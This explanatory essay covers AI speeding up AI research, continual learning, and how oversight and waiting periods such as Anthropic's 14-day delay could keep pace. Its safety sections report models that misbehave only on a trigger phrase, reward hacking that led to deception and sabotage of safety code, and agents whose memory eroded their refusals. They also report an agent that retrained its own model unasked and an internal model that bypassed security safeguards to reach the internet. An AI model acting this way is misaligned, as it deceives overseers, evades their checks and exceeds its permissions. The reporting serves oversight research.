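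*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists the estimate's main weaknesses. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. The benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

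The cause is also hard to establish. METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and they tentatively attribute about 80% of it to AI. But progress has sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so its doubling comes on top of most of that earlier change. Still, the earlier change shows that a new training method can nearly double the pace without any feedback loop.

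According to a summary by the organisation Globaia, METR found that the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers. On their own, AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". A loop that depends on human researchers is easier to slow down than one that runs without them.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that the company wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed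 that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A rule that takes effect at a threshold may take effect late if a company and an outside evaluator with access to private data can disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

Part of the difficulty is converting individual productivity into overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress by making its staff more productive would take roughly ten times the gain it observed, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that a fivefold speed-up of labour would be enough. In the formula for combining labour and compute, again with equal weights, forty times the labour roughly doubles progress if ρ is −1, while five times is enough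 if ρ is −0.25. Redwood's title also expresses doubt about the fourfold figure itself. A smaller gain in productivity with weaker bottlenecks could produce the same overall pace as a larger gain with stronger ones, so the pace alone doesn't show how close the loop is to running by itself.

### Measuring research judgement

Research needs good judgement about experiments as well as fast coding. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tries to measure this judgement separately, using eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing which documents to train a language model on. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A fixed coding agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, then writes the code, runs it on a single GPU and reports back. The Researcher can't run experiments itself, so being better at programming gives it no direct advantage. Each attempt ends after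 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours overall.

For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and the same limits but without AI help in designing experiments. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The score is a ratio of computing time:

compute multiplier = GPU time the expert needs ÷ GPU time the model needs to reach the same result

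Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, meaning it would typically take about 17 hours to match what an expert achieves in 40. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results varied greatly between tasks. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, including pay.

Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. It would grow 16-fold in a year at the newer rate, compared with about 80% at the older one. But in the same experiment, the quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much compute they used, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Recent models therefore reach a good result much faster, but their final results have not improved at a correspondingly faster rate.

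The models' ideas may explain some of this. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the solutions by originality. Most of the solutions from the more efficient runs combined published techniques, and some modified one, but none contained a component that the classifier judged new. A search through about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs found none either. The human experts' solutions also all tuned, combined or modified existing methods. A 40-hour task may be too short for anyone to invent much.

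The models were also weak at telling real gains from luck. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A system that mistakes luck for progress when it changes its own training could adopt many useless changes and some harmful ones.

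TasteVal does not test whether models can choose a research problem, which a whole research programme also requires. It also gives the models an exact score, usually within ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing the choice of problems by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for human researchers' agreement with one another. The test rewards agreement with current opinion, so it could penalise a model for a correct judgement that researchers do not yet share. Even so, the result suggests that models are worse at judging research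 proposals than at designing experiments for a given proposal.

Jaffe and Sherburn calculated what their trend would imply if it held for all of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated that research productivity rises 9% per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, below the 15% needed for the self-improvement loop to sustain itself, but their estimate left out any improvement in experimental judgement. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier doubles every 4.6 points, or about 15% per point. Adding this effect would take the loop past the threshold under most of Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions, but only if AI directed every experiment and companies spent nothing on human researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop could sustain itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

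### *AI 2027* and what happened

The best-known forecast to include continual learning is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. In the scenario, by January 2027 a fictional company has a model that never finishes training. The company updates the model's weights every day, using data generated by the previous day's version. By September 2027, a successor is closing the gap with humans in learning efficiency. In this scenario, AI takes over research at the same time as the leading model starts to learn continuously, though the two need not occur together.

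The first of those dates is a month away. No company has announced a frontier model that works like this, although one might exist inside a laboratory, as in the scenario. Cursor's Tab was already updating more than once a day in 2025, but it was learning a single task from users' reactions. The scenario's model learns general skills from material it produces itself, and in published experiments such material has tended to stop yielding useful problems.

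In the forecasts behind the AI 2027 scenario, 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but the medians were later. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as predicted. A preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

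The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has since revised its forecasts several times. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts only slightly.

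METR's assessment then prompted a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By their definition, this arrives when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team working without AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

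Their reasoning starts from METR's central figures. If progress has doubled in speed and AI accounts for 80% of the change on a logarithmic scale, AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Reality trailed the scenario by a quarter or more in the earlier comparison, but that comparison covered many measures of progress, and this one covers only how much AI speeds up research. Either AI helps researchers more at a given level of ability than the scenario assumed, or METR's estimate is too high.

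Lifland and colleagues then projected the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of general ability | July or December 2027 |
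| Keep only those runs of their own model that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but most of the methods draw on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic, so if one date is wrong, the others probably are too. If one uses the 1.4-fold acceleration that METR found when it included other companies' models, AI's contribution falls from 1.7 to about 1.3. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the earlier version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Lifland and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was wrong, but say they couldn't reach firm conclusions about why. A surprising measurement is a good reason to change a forecast, but because so much of the evidence behind this one is secret, it would be better to have a second measurement before moving the date by a year or more.

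Other forecasts are somewhat later. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. In May 2026 Jack Clark, who heads the Anthropic Institute, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that by the end of 2028 someone would more likely than not be able to tell an AI system to "make a better version of yourself" and have it do so completely autonomously. These statements come from companies that are trying to build such systems. The companies have the best information, but they also have reasons to present their technology as powerful. However, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules when the company published its figures. Amodei made a similar call that month.

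Both supporters and critics of the forecasts have doubts about the extrapolations. Anthropic accepts that its exponential trends may turn out to be S-curves and that more compute and data may not give models the judgement of a great researcher, though it considers a stall unlikely. It argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that models already do this well. Gundlach and colleagues' analysis suggests the opposite, since they traced most of the efficiency gained up to 2023 to two rare design changes. If they are right, a system that only tunes and combines known methods could greatly speed up everyday research, but the next big advance could still be years away.

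### Two kinds of forecast

None of these dates for automated research is a forecast about continual learning. A superhuman AI researcher, as Lifland and colleagues define it, could be a model with fixed weights that a company replaces every few months. Clark's prediction could also come true without any model changing its own weights, because the "better version" could be a separate successor. In both cases, people could still test each new model before using it, unless new models arrived too quickly.

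Forecasts for continual learning, such as Douglas's for 2026 and Patel's of five to ten years, are fewer and rest on less data. No published trend in this area is comparable to TasteVal's or METR's, so forecasters have little to extrapolate from.

The two kinds of forecast still affect each other. If Patel is right that notes can't replace practice, an AI system without continual learning may struggle to run a months-long research project, and automated research could arrive later than 2027. If automated research does arrive in 2027, Patel's forecast of five to ten years would probably be too long, because a company could set thousands of automated researchers to work on continual learning.

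## Tests of whether oversight holds while a model keeps changing

Faster research would give overseers less time with each new model. If a model kept learning, its test results could also go out of date while people were using it. Evaluators can't read a model's behaviour from its weights, so they test it on a sample of requests and estimate how it would respond to others.

Suppose a model mishandles a share p of requests, for example by helping with something dangerous. The chance that N random requests reveal no failure is

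(1 − p)^N

If evaluators try 1,000 requests and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, or roughly three divided by the number of requests. To lower that bound to one in a million, they would need about three million requests without a failure.

Each update produces a slightly different model that evaluators haven't tested. Most small updates probably change little, so earlier test results are still some evidence, but nobody has a reliable rule for how small an update must be for those results to hold. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, raising a single setting noticeably changed a model's accuracy. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, point out that developers in safety-critical fields must therefore re-evaluate a model after each update, unless they have some guarantee in advance. Re-evaluation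 is often impractical because it takes too much time and computation or the old data is no longer available.

### Narrow training can change behaviour broadly

The best-known evidence that an update can change a model's behavior far beyond the update's subject comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan and colleagues. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, the model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The effect was much weaker on a broader set of questions.

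When the researchers used secure code instead, the effect disappeared. It also disappeared when they kept the insecure code but had users ask for it to teach a computer security class. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such code, as well as how to write it. A reviewer who checked only the code in the training data would have found no difference between the harmful set and the classroom set.

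In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. It also gave hostile answers to other questions, but only when the phrase was there, so an evaluator who didn't know the phrase would probably have passed the model.

Later work found a similar effect in more realistic training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming exercises from the company's own training. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more willing to deceive and sabotage. When asked to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to weaken the code about 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in chat-style tests,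 but it still misbehaved in some tasks as an agent.

These experiments show that such changes can happen, but not how often they would happen to a model that learned from everyday use. Betley and colleagues chose harmful examples on purpose, and the Anthropic team told the model about the cheats beforehand. The damage may also be easy to repair once someone notices it. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that a few hundred good examples could largely restore a model that had become misaligned in this way. But an evaluator could easily have missed the damage in the cases with the trigger phrase and the chat-style tests.

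### Drift in agents that learn from experience

An agent can also change without anyone giving it bad examples. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues tested agents that improve themselves by training their models, storing memories, writing tools or reorganising how they work. One coding agent refused about 99% of harmful requests at first, but only about 54% after it had built up a memory of its own past work, even though its weights hadn't changed. The likely reason is that the memory consisted of tasks the agent had completed, which made it more inclined to complete the next one.

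In another of their examples, a customer-service agent learned from its records that refunds led to high ratings, and began offering refunds to people who hadn't asked. The researchers also tested models that had generated their own training problems, including models from the Absolute Zero project, and found that this training made the models less safe. The problems were ordinary programming exercises, so filtering the data for harmful content would not have helped.

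A model's behavior may therefore change even while its weights are frozen, so overseers would need to repeat their tests when its memory grows, much as they would after a weight update.

### An agent that retrained its own model

In the experiments described so far, people set up the learning. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, describes an agent that started the learning without being asked. The researchers used the same open model to run an application that turned plain requests into a made-up query language and to run the coding agent that maintained the application. The application got every query in the test set wrong. The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect results and asked it to fix the problem, without mentioning training.

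The agent traced the fault to the shared model, retrained it and put the new version into use. This replaced the model that would power later copies of the agent.

Agents were more likely to propose retraining if they had access to the weights and to training tools, and less likely if there was an obvious fix in the application's code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the files suggested it, but they were less reliable at carrying out the whole update.

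The researchers also showed that such an update could have side effects. A retrained model could absorb sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the source. In another test, retraining removed a refusal the model had learned. Either change would affect every service using the model.

The system was staged, and the agent had every permission it needed. The result shows that a company could end up with self-directed training without deciding to have it. It isn't evidence that the agent wanted to change itself, because retraining was a reasonable way to fix an application that got everything wrong. Irregular recommends that companies control whether an agent may change a model, and separately evaluate and approve any resulting model.

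### Certifying an update in advance

If developers could prove that an update preserved some property of the model, they wouldn't need to test that property again. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for a "locally invariant domain", a region around the current weights in which every setting meets a given requirement. If an update moves the weights outside the region, software moves them to the nearest point inside it. The guarantee holds whatever data or learning rule produced the update, which would be especially useful for a system that chooses its own.

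In the one-weight model, for example, a weight of 3 turns an input of 2 into 6, and the loss is (2 × weight − 6)². If the loss must stay at or below 1, the safe region for the weight runs from 2.5 to 3.5. Training on the conflicting task, where the right answer is −2, would move the weight to −1, and the software would put it back to 2.5. This keeps the old task within its limit, but the loss on the new task falls only from 64 to 49, so the model hardly learns it.

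For a series of tasks, the weights have to stay where the tasks' safe regions all overlap. Here the new task's safe region runs from −1.5 to −0.5, which doesn't overlap with the old task's. Large networks have far more room, but each new requirement can only shrink the shared region or leave it unchanged.

In tests on small image benchmarks, hate-speech classification and adaptation to several languages, the method matched or beat standard ways of preventing forgetting. Finding the largest safe region exactly is intractable, so the researchers search for simpler shapes, such as boxes, that fit inside it. They also have to estimate the requirement from a finite number of examples, so there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong.

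A more basic limit is that someone has to write the requirement down and supply examples for scoring it. That might be possible for a requirement to refuse certain kinds of request, but not for a requirement to have no dangerous ability that nobody has thought of. The definition also doesn't cover performance on new tasks, so a model could gain a dangerous skill while still meeting every certified requirement.

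### Updates that people can undo

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, aim to make every update removable, which is a weaker goal but easier to achieve. They argue that the main drawback of continual learning in a released model is that the model loses its certification, since benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside approvals all apply to one exact file.

Their method uses the rounding in compressed models. Developers often store each weight in four bits, which allows only 16 values within a block of weights. If the allowed values were 0.1 apart, a stored weight of 0.3 would stand for everything between 0.25 and 0.35. An update could then move the weight to 0.33, and it would still round to 0.3. The researchers store new knowledge only in changes small enough to leave the rounded weights the same. The update is a separate file, and subtracting it restores the released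 model exactly. On published versions of two model families, the method stored 83% to 99% of a collection of new facts.

Liu and colleagues say explicitly that the old safety tests no longer apply, even though every weight stays very close to its released value. One of their failed training runs shows why. They moved every weight back inside its gap afterward, but the model was still useless. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, was about 2.1 million, compared with less than 30 for the working model. Even in a successful series of six updates, the score on one common-sense test fell by 13.7 points.

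The gaps also fill up. A developer then has to round the weights again and issue a new file, which the researchers call a major version. They call updates within the gaps minor versions. The distinction helps users identify which file they have, but it is a poor guide to behaviour, because a minor version can change what the model does more than a major one.

A more conventional method is regression testing, in which developers repeat a fixed set of tests after every change and roll back to the previous version if the results get worse. This works well for sudden damage but less well for slow drift. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests, and each update lowers that by 0.1 points. The result of a test with 1,000 requests varies by about 0.3 points by chance, so comparing each version with the previous one would show nothing unusual. After 50 updates, the rate would be 94%. Developers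 can catch this decline by comparing each version with the one that people last reviewed in full.

Rolling a model back restores its earlier weights, but it can't undo the disclosure of a secret the model has already revealed. It also deletes anything useful the model has learned since the earlier version. If a product like Cursor's Tab updated three times a day and its engineers found a fault after ten days, they would have 30 versions to discard or check, and a strong commercial reason to keep the model running while they investigated.

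### Faster reviewers and people in the loop

Developers could instead shorten the review by giving more of it to AI. Suppose a review takes people 60 days, and AI can do 80% of the work ten times as fast. That part falls from 48 days to 4.8, but people still need 12 days for the rest, so the review takes about 17 days. However fast the AI gets, the review can't take less than 12 days unless people hand over more of the work.

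A fast AI reviewer is useful only if it finds the problems. Anthropic's AI code reviewer missed most of the old bugs in the company's own test, and a deceptive model is harder to catch than a bug. A reviewer built from the same model as the system under review might also share its blind spots. If the reviewer keeps learning too, someone has to keep checking it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute found that the available methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

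In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), the researchers Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster argue that companies should build models to do AI research with people at every stage, from choosing a problem to interpreting the results, and should measure and train them for that ability. They expect this to be safer and more achievable than AI that improves itself alone. Measurements at AI companies give their view some support, since models are still worse at choosing research directions than at carrying them out.

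People who take part in each step have a better chance of understanding a change than people who see only the finished model. They also limit how fast the loop can run. If people do a fifth of the work in each turn and can't do it any faster, the loop can never run more than five times as fast as it does now. This limit helps oversight but puts a company at a disadvantage if its competitors have removed people from their loops. People can also take part without understanding what is happening. Engineers at Anthropic already receive code faster than they can check it, and a researcher who approves proposals all day may end up approving them with little scrutiny.

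### How much a system changes during a review

The remedies matter more or less depending on how fast the system changes. If its ability doubles every D days and a review takes T days, then by the end of the review its ability has grown by a factor of

2^(T/D)

| Ability doubles every | 14-day review | 60-day review | 90-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 1.06 times | 1.26 times | 1.41 times |
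| 90 days | 1.11 times | 1.59 times | 2 times |
| 30 days | 1.38 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 14 days | 2 times | 20 times | 86 times |

If a system's ability doubles every 90 days, it is only 11% more able at the end of a 14-day review than at the start, so the evaluators' results are probably still a fair guide. If its ability doubles every 14 days, the evaluators will have tested a system half as able as the one in use when the review ends. Doubling the pace of improvement has the same effect on this gap as doubling the length of the review.

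One can also work backwards. If evaluators decide that their results hold until ability has grown by a factor g, they have

D × log₂(g)

days to finish. For growth of 10%, that is about 12 days when D is 90, but less than two days when D is 14.

The formula assumes that the system keeps learning throughout the review and that its doubling time stays constant. If the doubling time shrinks, the figures in the table are too low. The formula also treats ability as a single number, but the growth that matters might be in one dangerous skill, which an average would not show. Byrnes warned that a learner may later work out how to do things it can't do now, so even an instant review would not cover everything. Freezing the system during the review keeps the factor at 1, which is the simplest argument for making developers wait.

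### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November, Dario Amodei proposed such a delay, though for models that help build other models rather than models that update themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

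The speed limit would be a legally required waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei describing a spectrum that runs from using AI to filter training data, which companies have done for years, to models that build their successors without any human understanding. He thinks AI may be capable of the second "in the near future" and that no company should allow it. The waiting period is meant to draw a line between the two.

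Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei, quoted in Reece's *Today's AI safety posts* (2026), says that even a short delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next one and gives human researchers more time to study it. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) adds that safety and security staff can still use the new model during the wait. The rule doesn't stop capability researchers from using the previous model.

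Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens it had already moved. Together, the delay and the staff moves could improve oversight more than the 14 days do, because they add people as well as time. The company says no safety incident prompted the delay.

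A mandatory wait before each model could help develop the next would limit how many generations fit into a year, even if all other work took no time. It would not limit how much each generation improves on the last.

| Wait | Most generations in a year | Growth in a year if each adds 10% | Growth in a year if each doubles ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 12 times | 67 million times |
| 60 days | 6 | 1.8 times | 64 times |
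| 90 days | 4 | 1.5 times | 16 times |

Training takes time too, so the real numbers are lower. If a generation takes 90 days now, a 14-day wait makes it 16% longer, and a 90-day wait doubles it. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because researchers can prepare the next training run with the older model while they wait. They could also save up ideas and test them with the new model, which would make the next generation's gain larger.

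The 14-day wait would therefore make little difference at today's pace. It would matter most if what Ord calls the generation time fell to weeks, because the loop could then run no faster than once every 14 days. But reviewers would have only two weeks for each model, a fraction of the time Amodei thinks the law should require. The wait would also end after 14 days whether or not anyone had finished testing, though other parts of his proposal would add conditions. According to Parekh, government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training, and companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety.

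### How others responded

The same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. The proposal, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. It would also require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each capability threshold. Reece says Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, and OpenAI with how much smarter than people it should get. In the formula, Amodei's wait gives reviewers more time, while OpenAI's limit would cap the growth.

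A cap would limit an enormous gain in a single generation, which a waiting period would miss. But it depends on a good measure of ability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that learned new skills through practice and reward might become much more able without predicting text any better, so perplexity could miss the kind of gain that matters most in a self-directed learner. OpenAI also expects the limits to change as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title, dismisses the proposal as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That goes too far, since a limit that can change can still restrict gains while it is in force, but so far the proposal contains no figures.

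OpenAI has encountered this problem in practice. In September, it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

The British government also responded to the prospect of self-improving AI that day, though not specifically to Amodei's plan. At a parliamentary hearing transcribed in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the prime minister read from a letter by the AI Security Institute. The institute warned that, if development continues as it is, AI may improve faster than people's means of controlling it, but said this was highly uncertain. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles for an international agreement: that people can tell when AI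 is going wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks, that independent experts can check them, and that AI serves the public good. Britain wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" on this basis when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. None of the principles sets a waiting period or any other time limit, and the review problem would arise under the first three.

Some critics think the 14-day wait is far too short. Olle Häggström thinks a company that believes it might destroy the world should stop unconditionally, whatever its competitors do. He assumes that six more generations would take AI beyond human control, so waiting 14 days for each would add only 84 days. The calculation is right on his assumptions, but it leaves out anything people might learn during the waits. A 14-day wait could be very useful if people found a serious fault in the second generation and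 stopped there.

Anthropic's reason for not waiting longer is competition. Amodei describes six weeks as a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) presents the gap between the 14 days he adopted and the 60 to 90 he recommends as a sign of investor pressure. A law that covered every company would remove part of that pressure, at least within one country.

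Others object to the whole approach. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, but thinks Amodei asserts without argument that careful management can make the risks very small. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responds to Amodei's first essay on pacing, from September. His main objection is that inspectors inside banks are effective only because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. This applies to the voluntary wait too, because a company that sets its own waiting period can also shorten it.

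### Waiting periods for a model without versions

Both the trial and the proposed law assume that a company finishes training a model on a particular day. A model that learned continuously would have no such day, so a regulator would have to choose another event to count time from.

If every update started a new 14-day wait, a model updated daily could never be used for capability research. If only the first release started one, the model could change without limit after that single wait. The law's condition of "significantly greater capabilities" doesn't solve this by itself. An update that made a model 1% more able would hardly count as significant, but 70 such updates would double its ability.

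A regulator could restart the waiting period whenever measured ability had grown by a set percentage since the last full review. If ability doubled every 90 days, a 50% threshold would restart the wait about every 53 days, and a 10% threshold would restart it about every 12 days, before a 14-day wait had finished. The regulator would also need a quick and reliable measure of ability, and the model's developer would have to run it after almost every update.

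It might be more practical to save a frozen copy of the model at set intervals. Evaluators would test the copy, and researchers could use only copies that had completed the wait, while the live model continued to learn and serve customers. If the live model's ability doubled every 90 days, the approved copy would be about 10% less able after a 14-day wait, which a company could probably accept. If it doubled every 14 days, the copy would be only half as able after the same wait, and the temptation to use the live model would be much stronger. Customers would also be using a version that nobody had reviewed.

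The waiting period would work least well for a system that directs its own training. If such a system improves itself as it works, its updates are the research that the waiting period is supposed to postpone, so keeping it away from the company's other projects would achieve little. To comply, the company would have to stop updating the system's weights for 14 days.
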